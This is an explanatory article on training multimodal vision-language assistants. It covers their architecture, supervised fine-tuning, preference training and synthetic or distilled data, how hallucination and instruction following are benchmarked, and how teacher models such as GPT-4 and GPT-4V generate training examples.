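# Training multimodal assistants to follow instructions: synthetic data, fine-tuning and human preferences

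## What the model is and what each stage of training does

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read documents and charts, interpret medical scans and operate software from screenshots. A multimodal assistant is a VLM that can handle whatever request a user makes about an image. Developers train the network to do this in stages, first on images paired with text, then on requests paired with good answers, and finally on judgements about which of two answers is better.

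### From a photograph to an answer

Most VLMs have three parts. A vision encoder turns an image into a list of vectors (ordered rows of numbers). A connector, which is a small network, converts these into vectors the language model can take as input. The language model, of the kind behind text chatbots, then produces the answer. Vo's introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) divides the typical model in much the same way, and *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) calls this arrangement the prevalent one.

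Developers usually start with a pretrained image encoder and a pretrained language model. A common choice of encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. Only the connector starts out untrained, so it is often trained first.

A photograph in OpenAI's 2023 paper on GPT-4 shows a man ironing clothes on a board fixed to a yellow taxi in city traffic. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) asked LLaVA, their early open assistant, "What is unusual about this image?" This example is easy to follow from pixels to words because LLaVA has a very simple connector.

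LLaVA's encoder is a version of CLIP that works on square patches 14 pixels wide. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 16 rows of 16 patches, 256 in all. The encoder turns the raw colour values of each patch into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every patch's vector with information from all the others, so the vector for a piece of the ironing board depends on the taxi beneath it. The encoder outputs 256 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, plus one for the whole image, which is why *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the size of this encoder's output as 257 × 1,024.

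Now write the 256 patch vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix Z. The connector in LLaVA is one multiplication:

H = W·Z

W is a matrix of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and it is the same for every image. If the language model represents each word as a vector of 4,096 numbers, W needs 4,096 rows and 1,024 columns, or about 4.2 million weights, compared with billions in the language model. H then has 256 columns, each the same length as a word vector. Training still has to find a W that produces columns that the language model can use.

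Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token enters the model as a vector called its embedding. The columns of H, now called visual tokens, join the same sequence as the question. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the step in a later model, Qwen2.5-VL: the patch vectors go into the context "like the embedding of any other token". The language model then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next token of the answer. The software picks one, say "The", adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the model produces a marker that ends the answer. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

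p(y | v, x) = p(y₁ | v, x) · p(y₂ | v, x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | v, x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here v stands for the visual tokens, x for the tokens of the request and y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the answer. Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues (2026) use this formulation for a recent open model in *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report*, and note that visual tokens serve only as input because the model generates only text. Each later stage of training changes the weights, which shifts these probabilities. LLaVA's training resulted in a reply that correctly identified a man ironing clothes on the back of a van and discussed at some length how unsafe it looked.

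Newer models keep the same basic design but change the details. In Qwen3-VL, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, the connector is a two-layer network that merges each block of 2 × 2 patches into one visual token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). This cuts the number of visual tokens to a quarter and reduces the computation needed to process large images.

A few models have no separate encoder. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), from Google DeepMind, describes a family in which most sizes have a separate vision encoder of 150 or 550 million weights. The model with 12 billion weights instead uses a single matrix multiplication on patches of 48 by 48 pixels. In *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) conclude that the early layers of this model do what the encoder would otherwise do. They also say that most multimodal models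 still use the older design. The stages after pretraining use requests and answers, so they should be much the same with or without a separate encoder.

### Why captions are not enough

Captioned images are the obvious training data because the web has so many of them. Li and colleagues at Salesforce trained BLIP-2, released in January 2023, on 129 million captioned images. They froze the encoder and the language model, meaning that training didn't change their weights, and trained only the connector between them.

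Liu and colleagues gave BLIP-2 the ironing photograph and the same question about what was unusual. Its output was "a man is sitting on the back of a yellow cab". This is a passable caption but useless as an answer, because it leaves out the ironing, which is the unusual part.

The training data explain the failure fairly well. The only texts BLIP-2's connector learned from were descriptions, so training pushed it towards vectors that make a description likely. Because the right output was always a caption, the connector could not learn from these data to distinguish "describe this" from "what is odd here?" or "how many people are there?" *InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up that shares several authors with BLIP-2, calls caption data "too limited" for tasks that need more than a description.

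One photograph is weak evidence, and BLIP-2 does follow some requests. Li and colleagues show it holding short conversations and telling stories about images. But the language model in those examples was FlanT5, which Google had already trained on written instructions, so the ability probably came mainly from FlanT5 rather than from training on captions.

The remedy, instruction tuning, also came from text-only models. Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token of a web page. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues stress in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that this objective differs from doing what a user asks. Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google had already proposed a solution in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021). They took more than 60 existing text datasets, wrote ten templates for each that phrased its task as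 a plain instruction ("Please translate this sentence to French"), and trained a language model further on the mixture. They wanted the model to learn to follow instructions in general, including for kinds of task not in the mixture. In 2023, Liu and colleagues extended instruction tuning to images using requests and answers that GPT-4 wrote, and Dai and colleagues did so by recasting 26 existing datasets as instructions.

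### The stages in order

**Pretraining on image-text pairs** teaches the model to produce the text that goes with an image, such as a caption or the words printed on a sign. It often starts with an alignment phase that trains only the connector. Qwen3-VL's developers used about 67 billion tokens for this phase. They then trained all three parts of the model on roughly two trillion more tokens, including text-only data so that the model would keep its language ability.

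Training stages vary between models. Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Molmo and PixMo*, skipped the alignment phase for their open model Molmo and trained everything together from the start, with larger adjustments for the connector so that it could catch up. Pretraining is also not clearly separate from the next stage, since *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* lists question answering among the pretraining data.

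**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model on instruction examples, each made up of an image, a request about it and a target answer. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the target answer more probable. For the ironing photograph, an example would pair the question about what is unusual with an answer about a man ironing on a taxi. The training objective can stay the same as in pretraining. *InternVL3.5* (2025), which describes a family of open models, keeps the same objective for SFT but switches to higher-quality conversations. SFT uses much less data than pretraining. The SFT set for Qwen3-VL holds about 1.2 million examples, a third of which contain no image.

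Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model only good answers. Because probabilities add up to one, raising the target answer's probability lowers the combined probability of all other answers. But the example doesn't show which of those answers are harmless rewordings and which are serious mistakes. The rewording "A man irons a shirt on a cab" and the mistake "Two men are washing a cab" are both treated as text that differs from the target.

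**Preference training** adds the missing information through preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same image and request, with a label marking the better one. For example, a user might share a photograph of an open refrigerator containing yogurt and a box of strawberries, and ask whether there is any strawberry yogurt. One answer is "Yes", and the other is "No, but there are strawberries and some yogurt". The label marks the second as better, and training makes it more probable relative to the first.

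*InternVL3.5* gives much the same reason for following SFT with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its outputs. According to the paper, the core advantage of reinforcement learning over the earlier stages is that it introduces negative samples, which prune the low-quality outputs the model might produce.

A preference label is only relative, so one answer is preferred even when both are poor. But the answers in a pair usually come from the model in training or a closely related model, so the labels cover mistakes the model really makes. Ouyang and colleagues used preference labels to train a text-only model. They had people write demonstrations for SFT, then had people rank the model's own outputs. They used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which output a person would prefer, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the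 language model's score under it. Other methods leave out the reward model and learn from the pairs directly.

In current systems, preference training is often one part of a larger final stage. Qwen3-VL's last stage is reinforcement learning on two kinds of material. For mathematics or coding problems, a program can check whether the answer is right. For open-ended requests, the developers reward helpfulness, factual accuracy and suitable style, as judged by other models. Some developers stop before reinforcement learning. Shapourian and colleagues list it as the usual last step but leave it for future work.

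### Who writes the examples

All of these stages need many texts and labels, and having people write them is slow and expensive. Synthetic data are training examples that a model or a program writes, wholly or in part. The simplest kind needs no model. Deitke and colleagues used a program to make 826,000 examples, each pairing a drawing of a watch face set to a random time with a question about the time. Because the program chose each time, it could fill in the correct answer without anyone looking at the picture.

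For most requests no such program exists, so developers use another model to supply answers or scores. That model is the teacher, and the model they train on its output is the student. Training a student to reproduce a teacher's answers is called distillation. For example, a developer might train a small model for phones to reproduce a large commercial VLM's explanation of a photographed electricity bill. A teacher can also supply its probabilities for each token, which show how likely it found the alternatives. The developers of Qwen3-VL used both forms of distillation for their smaller models, between SFT and reinforcement learning.

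Distillation from commercial models is common enough to bother people who build open ones. Deitke and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the strongest open-weight VLMs relied heavily on synthetic data from proprietary systems, which left researchers without basic knowledge of how to build a good VLM from scratch. In 2026, Shapourian and colleagues made nearly the same complaint about many competitive open models.

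A teacher's answers can be wrong, and with images the most familiar error is hallucination, a statement in an answer that the image does not support. Liu and colleagues report that LLaVA, shown a photograph of a refrigerator, answered yes when asked whether it contained strawberry-flavoured yogurt, although the photograph showed only yogurt and, separately, strawberries. They suggest that the model at times treats an image as a "bag of patches" and so combines things that appear in different places. A statement can be a hallucination even if it happens to be true. If LLaVA had added that the yogurt was a day old, that would count as one, because nothing in the photograph shows the yogurt's age. If a teacher writes "yes" about the strawberry yogurt and nobody removes the example, SFT makes that answer more probable in the student, just as it would a correct one.

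## How to test an assistant that answers questions about images

Developers need to choose their tests before they make any training data, partly because a poorly chosen test can reward the wrong behaviour. Developers of early captioning models relied on scores such as CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions that people wrote for the same image. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) compared versions of a model called TopDown trained with and without CIDEr as the direct target. Targeting CIDEr raised the score from 107.6 to 117.2, but it also raised the share of captions that mentioned an object missing from the image, from 8.4% to 13.6%.

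The other reason is leakage, where test questions or images end up in the training data and a model can score well from memory. This happens easily because datasets draw on the same few sources. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025) built a small training set from 5,000 validation photographs in COCO, a public collection with labelled objects and human captions. They added 100 instructions from IFEval, a text-only test of instruction following. Several popular tests also use COCO's validation photographs, so those tests and IFEval would not be fair tests of a model trained on this set. Shiono and colleagues evaluated their own models on other material.

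Some test makers try to keep their test items out of training data. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) built the test MMHal-Bench with images from the validation and test portions of a different collection, and wrote every question from scratch. Developers can also search a finished training dataset for test items and delete them, but only if they know which tests they will run.

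### Counting hallucinations

The oldest measure still in wide use is CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in the same 2018 paper. A program goes through a model's description and picks out every word that refers to one of 80 object types in COCO. It maps synonyms to a single type ("player" becomes "person") and makes sure that a hot dog does not count as a dog. It then checks each object against the objects that COCO's annotators outlined or mentioned in their captions. There are two rates:

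CHAIR per object = absent objects named / all objects named

CHAIR per response = responses naming at least one absent object / all responses

Suppose a model names 8 objects in a photograph of a kitchen, but 2 of them, a microwave and a clock, are not there. The error rate per object is 2/8, or 25%. If 4 of the model's 10 descriptions contain at least one absent object, the error rate per response is 40%, however many absent objects each of those 4 contains.

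The original paper counted sentences, since captions in 2018 were usually one sentence long. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) counts whole descriptions of up to 512 tokens. Longer descriptions give a model more chances to make mistakes, so rates per response are comparable only at similar lengths. The choice of images also matters. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) uses 500 random photographs from COCO's validation set.

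Object HalBench applies the same idea but words the request for a detailed description in eight different ways, which makes the result more stable. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reports that on this test LLaVA named absent objects in 63.0% of its responses, GPT-4V in 13.6% and the paper's own model, also called RLHF-V, in 12.2%.

The check behind that last comparison, in which a small open model looks as reliable as GPT-4V, covers only 80 object types, which don't include strawberries or yogurt, and ignores colours, numbers and positions. When Yu and colleagues had people mark every kind of hallucination in answers to 146 more varied requests, they found at least one hallucination in 55.5% of RLHF-V's answers and 45.9% of GPT-4V's.

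A model can also lower its CHAIR rate by saying less. *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) detects this by also measuring coverage, the share of the visible objects in an image that the model's description mentions. Annotators listed these objects for each of 1,004 images, including the floor and the carpet. If the kitchen has 12 listed objects and the description above gets 6 of them right, its coverage is 50%. A model that mentions only the sink has a perfect CHAIR rate of zero, but its coverage is 8%.

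In AMBER's 2023 results, 30.7% of GPT-4V's descriptions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, against 23.6% for Qwen-VL, an early Alibaba model. But GPT-4V covered 67.1% of the objects and Qwen-VL only 49.4%, and GPT-4V's error rate per object was slightly lower (4.6% against 5.5%). GPT-4V made mistakes in more of its descriptions because it described more objects. Which behaviour is better depends on the user. Rohrbach and colleagues cite research in which visually impaired people disagreed about whether they wanted captions to be complete or correct.

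AMBER also has yes/no questions about objects, their attributes and whether two things touch. Early models answered "yes" far too often. When the right answer was "no", the first LLaVA got 21% of the questions right and GPT-4V got 90%.

MMHal-Bench tests hallucination in open-ended answers. It has 96 questions of eight types, including counting, spatial relations and things that are not in the image. Sun and colleagues wrote the questions to make a version of LLaVA hallucinate. GPT-4, given only text, compares each answer with a human-written answer and a list of objects in the image.

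Sun and colleagues report that GPT-4's judgments of two models' answers matched people's in 94% of cases. Yu and colleagues found GPT-4 unreliable on the same benchmark because the written annotations were incomplete, so they had people look for hallucinations instead. Both findings can be true, since GPT-4 can detect only the errors that the annotations cover. Sun and colleagues also warn that short or evasive answers can score well.

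### Following instructions

An answer can describe an image accurately without following the user's instructions. *MIA-Bench* (Qian, Ye and colleagues at Apple, 2024) tests for this with 400 images, each paired with a request made up of several parts. In one request, the model must imagine being the dog in the photograph, list two objects it can see without moving its head, use bullet points and stay within 20 words. Taking the dog's point of view is worth 4 points, and each other part is worth 2. GPT-4o listed a guitar and a car, but the dog couldn't see the car because it was behind the man, so GPT-4o got 2 of the 4 points for point of view and 8 out of 10 overall. Another model got the objects right but left out the bullet points, and also scored 8.

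MIA-Bench is now saturated. The best score in 2024 was 88.6. In a 2025 comparison by the developers of Qwen3-VL, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and the largest Qwen3-VL model all scored between 90.0 and 92.7, and a Qwen3-VL model with only 4 billion weights scored 91.0. Scores also vary with who runs the test. The developers report 91.1 for the 8-billion-weight Qwen3-VL, but *MM-IFEval-Pro* (Xiao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports 84.9, a gap more than twice the spread among the leading models.

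Newer tests use constraints that a program can check, such as "exactly four sentences". MM-IFEval-Pro has 1,279 items in Chinese and English. Each request carries three such constraints on average, and the score is the average share that the model meets. In some items, the image contains a printed instruction that differs from the user's request. In one example, the printed instruction is to classify a restaurant review as positive or negative, but the user asks only for the text in the image. Qwen3-VL-8B replied "Negative" instead of copying out the text. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a 2026 model, scores 74.5, and Qwen3-VL-8B scores 78.7. The published results cover only fairly small open models.

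Checkable constraints mostly concern the form of an answer, so a high score is weak evidence that the model used the image. After Xiao and colleagues trained InternVL3.5-8B on similar constraints, its score on their test rose from 64.6 to 87.6, but its score on the image-perception part of MM-IFEval, an older test, went from 34 to 33.

In *Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs*, He, Ju and colleagues (2026) test models with VC-IFEval, a set of 300 requests whose constraints refer to the image. GPT-4o first judges whether an answer meets the constraints. It then compares that answer with one the same model wrote without the image, and decides whether seeing the image helped. The final score is the average of the two results, so a model that meets the constraints on 80% of items and benefits from the image on 60% scores 70. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which He and colleagues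 call a leading open model, scored 67.3.

Shiono and colleagues test whether a model follows instructions that conflict with its usual behavior. A model classifying film reviews has to output "negative" for a positive review and "positive" for a negative one. A model that gives the usual labels fails, even if it correctly identifies the sentiment of every review.

### Comparing whole answers

These tests don't measure which assistant people would rather use. The direct way to measure this is to have people label preference pairs that contain one answer from each assistant, without naming the models. Sun and colleagues collected such labels as training data, but they work equally well as a test. Their annotators first chose the answer with fewer hallucinations and used helpfulness only to break ties, which keeps a fluent answer with made-up details from beating a plain, correct one.

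The usual summary is a win rate, with each tie counted as half a win. If model A wins 100 of 200 comparisons, ties 40 and loses 60, its win rate is (100 + 20)/200, or 60%. Chance alone could move that figure by about six points either way, so 200 comparisons are enough to show that A is ahead but not to measure its lead precisely.

Human comparisons are slow, so many developers use another model as the judge. For LLaVA-Bench, Liu and colleagues generated 90 questions, three for each of 30 COCO validation images, with the GPT-4 pipeline that had produced LLaVA's training data. GPT-4 accepted only text at the time, so it wrote a reference answer to each question from the image's captions and object positions. It then read the same text alongside LLaVA's answer and the reference, and marked both answers from 1 to 10. LLaVA's score is its marks as a percentage of the reference's, so 7 against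 8 would be 87.5%. LLaVA scored 85.1% overall.

GPT-4 judges the answers using COCO captions, without access to the image. If LLaVA describes a car's number plate as yellow and no caption mentions the plate, GPT-4 cannot determine whether the detail is correct or hallucinated. A second version of the test replaces the captions with detailed descriptions written by people. This reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because even a good description omits some details.

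Judges can also reward length. Sun and colleagues trained LLaVA further with ordinary RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), and its LLaVA-Bench score rose from 86.3 to 93.4 while its MMHal-Bench score stayed at 1.8. They attributed this to longer answers that were no less prone to hallucination. LLaVA-Bench also has little room left to measure improvement. Liu and colleagues intended its reference answers as an approximate upper bound, but by late 2023 Sun and colleagues' best model scored 110% on the reasoning questions and 95.6% overall.

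Another reason to distrust the LLaVA-Bench score is that GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's training answers, the test questions and the reference answers, and also graded the responses. Training pushed LLaVA to write like GPT-4, so some of its score may reflect that resemblance. LLaVA may also have learned mistakes from GPT-4, such as assuming that a kitchen has a clock, which GPT-4 would then miss when grading. The LLaVA-Bench results can't show how large either effect is. MIA-Bench raises a similar doubt because GPT-4o was both its judge and its top scorer, though GPT-4o may well have been the best model at the time.

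A partial remedy is to use a judge from a different model family and check a sample of its decisions against people's. In a check on 400 items, He and colleagues found that people agreed with GPT-4o about 90% of the time. Qwen2.5-VL, which they tried as a second judge, agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of direct judgements. But a Qwen2.5-VL model had also written their training answers, so the second judge came from the same model family as the teacher.

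### Questions that need no image

Models can answer many questions about images without seeing the image. Liu and colleagues report that text-only GPT-4 got 70.75% of the illustrated questions right on ScienceQA, a school science test. *MMGist* (2026) reports the same problem more recently, with text-only accuracy of 66.7% on AI2D, a test about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which is meant to require expert knowledge. According to the paper, this happens because the wording or the answer options give the answer away, or because general knowledge is enough.

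The remedy is a control run in which the model answers every question again without the image. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) argues that this isolates how far a model relies on a question's phrasing. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models got 49–60% of 960 multiple-choice questions right without the image and 57–94% with it. Some of the correct answers without the image were lucky guesses among the options.

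*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) ran a control in which five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 4,751 questions without the images. For 2,190 of the questions (46%), at least one model gave the correct answer. This count errs on the high side, because any of the five models could have guessed correctly.

Average scores can hide large differences between tasks. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found that removing the images barely changed scores on some tasks and lowered them by up to 60 points on others. On one multiple-choice task with a fixed layout, Gemma 4 31B scored 100% without the images.

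Fine-tuning can teach these shortcuts, so the control is especially important after training. *SurgCheck* (2026) tested a model fine-tuned to answer questions about surgical images. On questions about what action was taking place, the model scored 79.4 with the image and 72.6 without it. Rewording the questions to remove the clues lowered its score to 29.7, even with the image.

Tests of whether a model declines to answer can have the same flaw. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) shows that in two parts of one such benchmark, the question text alone is enough to tell unanswerable questions from answerable ones almost perfectly.

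When a test is run without its images, counting refusals as wrong answers would make it seem to depend on images more than it does. VideoMME, a test about videos, reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored below 15% without the video. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) reported 41.4% for the same model and attributes the difference to the prompt, because slightly rewording it made models that had refused to answer start guessing. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, GPT-5.5 gave an empty reply to 79% of the questions without images.

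A high score without the image can also be a sign of leakage, since the model may have memorised the question and its answer. *Watch Before You Answer* raises this possibility for some training data. But testing without the image doesn't distinguish memorisation from good guessing, and it misses cases where the model recognises a leaked image, so it is still necessary to keep test images out of the training data.

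### A short test plan

A team training its own assistant could proceed as follows:

1. List the test images and questions before making any data, and keep them out of every training stage.
2. Run AMBER and report CHAIR together with coverage and answer length. If CHAIR and coverage both fall, the model has probably just become terser. Have people mark all hallucinations in 100 to 150 varied answers as well, since AMBER's automatic count covers only objects.
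3. Use MM-IFEval-Pro for constraints on form and VC-IFEval for constraints that depend on the image.
4. Have people compare the new model's answers with those of the model it started from. If a model judges the rest, choose one unrelated to the teacher, let it see the image and check a sample of its verdicts.
5. Repeat every question-answering test with the image removed and a prompt that asks for a best guess. Report both scores, and count refusals separately. For multiple-choice tests, *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) adds a run that keeps the image and the options but removes the question, which shows whether the options give the answer away.

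## Writing the training examples with a stronger model

Once a team has its tests, it can start making instruction examples. Many developers have a stronger model write them. This method goes back to LLaVA in 2023, when the stronger model could not take images as input.

### GPT-4 writes about pictures it cannot see

GPT-4 took only text, so Liu and colleagues gave it the descriptions people had already written for each COCO photograph, about five captions and a list of objects with their positions. Each position is a box defined by four numbers, the object's left, top, right and bottom edges as fractions of the picture's width and height. The line "person: [0.681, 0.242, 0.774, 0.694]" places a person between 68% and 77% of the way across and between 24% and 69% of the way down.

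The simplest way to get instruction examples from captions is to put a request such as "Describe the image concisely" in front of each one. Liu and colleagues did this with 595,000 captioned web images for the phase that trains only the connector. For fine-tuning they wanted more variety and some reasoning, so they sent captions and bounding boxes to GPT-4 with a longer prompt. They told it to act as a visual assistant looking at an image and to write a conversation with someone curious about the photograph. The questions had to cover topics such as the number of objects and their relative positions. GPT-4 could include only questions it could answer confidently, but these could be about things clearly absent from the image.

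The prompt also contained a few examples that Liu and colleagues had designed by hand to show GPT-4 what format and tone to use. These seed examples are the only human annotation they added. In one, the captions describe a red fire hydrant deep in snow, and the questions range from the hydrant's colour to what the scene suggests about the city's winter. Liu and colleagues didn't always follow their own prompt when designing the seeds. In another example, they ask whether a skier is doing cross-country or downhill, then answer that the photograph doesn't make this clear but that it is probably cross-country.

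The process used a separate prompt for each type of example and produced 58,000 conversation examples, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 answers that involve reasoning. Together they cover about 80,000 photographs.

One of the photographs shows people loading a car. GPT-4 received five captions for it, including "People try to fit all of their luggage in an SUV", "Luggage surrounds a vehicle in an underground parking area" and one describing the vehicle as black. It also received twelve bounding boxes, for three people, two backpacks, two suitcases, a bicycle and four cars. From this text, GPT-4 wrote the question "What type of vehicle is featured in the image?" and answered that it was a black SUV, taking the colour from one caption and the type from another.

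Liu and colleagues completed the example by replacing the captions and boxes with the photograph, so the student model has to extract from the image the information that GPT-4 took from the text.

For the reasoning type, GPT-4 wrote a question about the challenges the people face. Its answer was that they must fit everything in without the luggage blocking the driver's view. No caption mentions the driver's view, so GPT-4 supplied that part from general knowledge.

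The detailed description of the same scene shows how errors get in. It puts a backpack near the left rear wheel, but neither the captions nor the boxes mention a wheel. It puts a suitcase near the centre of the parking area, although the suitcase's box is at the far left. It places another car slightly to the left of the SUV, but all three other cars have boxes at the SUV's right edge or beyond it. It also counts two backpacks and two suitcases, but one backpack box and one suitcase box overlap by about 95%, so an annotator may well have labelled a single bag twice. Looking at the photograph would settle this, but GPT-4 had only the captions and box coordinates.

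### What each type of example added

Liu and colleagues then trained versions of LLaVA on parts of the data and tested them on the 90 questions of LLaVA-Bench. The example counts below are calculated from the size of each part.

| Instruction examples used | Approximate number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 21.5 |
| Conversations only | 58,000 | 73.8 |
| Conversations, 5% of descriptions, 10% of reasoning | 67,000 | 80.5 |
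| Descriptions and reasoning | 100,000 | 81.9 |
| All three types | 158,000 | 85.1 |

The scores are LLaVA's marks as a percentage of the marks given to text-only GPT-4's reference answers, so a score of 85.1 does not mean that 85.1% of LLaVA's answers were correct.

Going from no instruction tuning to conversations only raised the score most, which fits the failure of caption-trained models described earlier. Adding about 9,000 descriptions and reasoning answers to the conversations raised it by another 6.7 points, while the remaining 91,000 examples added only 4.6, so variety seems to have mattered more than quantity. The descriptions and reasoning answers even helped with conversational questions, where the score rose from 76.5 with conversations only to 83.1 with all the data.

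GPT-4 wrote these test questions as well as the training data, so the second version of LLaVA-Bench is a useful check. It has 60 questions about 24 images that are more varied and include memes and paintings. LLaVA scored 67.3 on these questions and BLIP-2 scored 38.1. Instruction tuning therefore still helps on unfamiliar images, but the score of 85.1 overstates how close LLaVA came to GPT-4.

### More text, or a teacher that can see

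One remedy for missing information is to give the teacher more text. For *SVIT*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2023) used 108,000 photographs from Visual Genome, where people have described an average of 42 regions of each picture. Text-only GPT-4 wrote 4.2 million question-answer pairs and descriptions from these region descriptions, along with captions and bounding boxes. Zhao and colleagues checked the output for 20 images by hand and judged that about 5% of the questions could have had a better answer.

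This was a small check by the people who made the data, but they found several kinds of error. Some came from the human annotations. One COCO caption mentions three men and an older woman near a man at a mirror, when there are two men and a woman, and GPT-4 had no way to notice the mistake. Some answers were true but evasive. Asked what a boat's paint revealed about its maintenance, GPT-4 explained that faded paint would suggest neglect and fresh paint would suggest care, but it didn't say which applied to the boat. In other answers GPT-4 got the scene wrong, such as when it gave the wrong location for a telephone in a room.

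Deitke and colleagues tried the same approach for Molmo, using captions that people had dictated and that averaged 196 words. A text-only model wrote 214,000 question-answer pairs from these captions. Molmo averaged 76.9 over eleven tests with the pairs and 77.0 without them, so they added little to an already varied training set.

By late 2023 OpenAI offered GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and researchers quickly switched to it. In *To See is to Believe*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2023) gave it 110,000 COCO photographs with finer object annotations from the LVIS project. GPT-4V wrote a conversation and a description for each photograph, and the resulting 220,000 examples make up the LVIS-Instruct4V dataset. It has more words per example for colour, material, position and similar details than LLaVA's data.

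Wang and colleagues then replaced the GPT-4 data in LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA's successor, with their own. With a language model of 13 billion weights, the score on LLaVA-Bench's more varied images rose from 70.7 to 76.7. On MM-Vet, a test of combined visual skills, it rose from 35.4 to 40.2. But on POPE, which asks yes/no questions about whether an object is in the picture, the score fell from 85.9 to 85.3, and with a smaller language model it fell to 84.0.

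The POPE result is odd if letting the teacher see the image is supposed to prevent hallucination. A likely explanation is that text-only GPT-4 could already identify the common objects present from COCO's bounding boxes. Access to the image added colours, textures and printed words, which POPE does not test.

*ShareGPT4V* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) concentrated on image descriptions. It opens with a photograph of a railway station whose COCO captions differ on whether the train is arriving or leaving. In LLaVA's data, the people are waiting for the train to arrive, and someone may have set down a backpack while waiting. GPT-4V described a green train moving away from Platform 2 and copied out the text of two warning signs.

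Chen and colleagues had GPT-4V caption about 100,000 images from several sources, with extra instructions for each source. For landmarks, for instance, it had to give the name and location, so that the Eiffel Tower would not be described as just "a tall iron tower". They then used these captions to replace a small part of other models' fine-tuning data. Replacing 3.5% of the data for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 raised its score on MMBench, a general test, by 1.3 points, and replacing 14.5% for the first LLaVA raised its score by 2.7 points.

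GPT-4V was too expensive for the millions of captions that pretraining takes. Chen and colleagues therefore trained their own captioning model on the 100,000 captions and used it to describe another 1.2 million images, which took about 44 days of computing time on one A100, a data-centre chip. Ten volunteers compared its captions with GPT-4V's on 100 images. They preferred GPT-4V's in 38.2% of cases and the new model's in 35.3%, and found the rest comparable.

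The copy also picked up GPT-4V's writing style. Its caption for a boy at bat mentions the "intensity in his eyes" and compares his body to a coiled spring. This is a poor example for an assistant that should describe only what it sees, though volunteers may enjoy it.

### Letting a program draw the picture

A teacher model that takes images as input can still misread them, especially dense charts or pages of small print. Deitke and colleagues avoided this problem in PixMo-Docs by generating the images from code. For example, a language model might write a short program that draws a bar chart of a café's sales, with 120 cups on Monday and 95 on Tuesday. A second language model reads the program, without the chart, and writes "How many more cups did the café sell on Monday than on Tuesday?" with the answer 25. It takes both numbers from the code, so it can't misjudge the height of a bar.

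For the real version, Deitke and colleagues used seven programming tools to make charts, tables, diagrams and documents such as menus. They added an invented persona to each request to vary the results. A request for a restaurant menu, with the persona of a barbecue enthusiast from Tennessee, produced a Southern fusion menu on a wooden background. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the code for 255,000 images, and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini wrote 2.3 million question-answer pairs about them.

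Removing PixMo-Docs from Molmo's fine-tuning lowered the eleven-test average from 76.9 to 75.8, mainly because scores fell on tests with documents. Removing PixMo-Clocks, the set of 826,000 drawn watch faces, didn't change the average, but none of the eleven tests involves telling the time. On a separate clock-reading test, Molmo did far better than other VLMs of 2024, including commercial ones, but worse than models built only to read clocks. Program-drawn data seems to teach the skill it depicts, even when a general average doesn't show the improvement.

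The watch faces came from about 50 watch bodies and 160,000 realistic dials, some with no second hand or with pictures behind the hands. This variety matters because a student model trained on one clean drawing style may fail on photographs. Code can also produce unreadable pictures. If a label runs off the edge of a chart, for example, the answer may be correct but impossible to find in the image. The method can't produce a street scene or a full refrigerator, so developers still need photographs of these and a teacher model that takes images as input.

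### Checking while writing

The early methods mostly generated examples once and kept what came out. Zeng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *VISA*, describe a system from the phone maker vivo that checks each example as it goes along. It makes requests with several constraints, such as a word limit or a required mention of where two objects are. The teacher, Qwen3.5-27B, works through four steps for each image:

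1. It decides which constraints suit the picture, since a question about spatial relations makes little sense for a close-up portrait. It can also propose a new type of constraint, provided that it comes with a working check.
2. It drafts four requests. The software turns each one into a vector and measures the distance to the most similar request already in the dataset. If these distances are 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, it keeps the second draft, which is the least like anything it has.
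3. The teacher writes an answer. Code checks things like word counts, and a language model judges constraints about the content of the image. If a check fails, the teacher repairs the answer or simplifies the request, and the system discards the example if repeated attempts don't help.
4. The student, Qwen3.5-4B, tries the same request. The system records which constraints it broke and uses those types more often in later rounds.

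Over 126 rounds, the list of constraint types grew from 76 to 310, and the system accepted 15,668 examples, about 65% of them without repair. The student could already handle 82.6% of the accepted examples easily. Zeng and colleagues keep these to preserve common behaviour.

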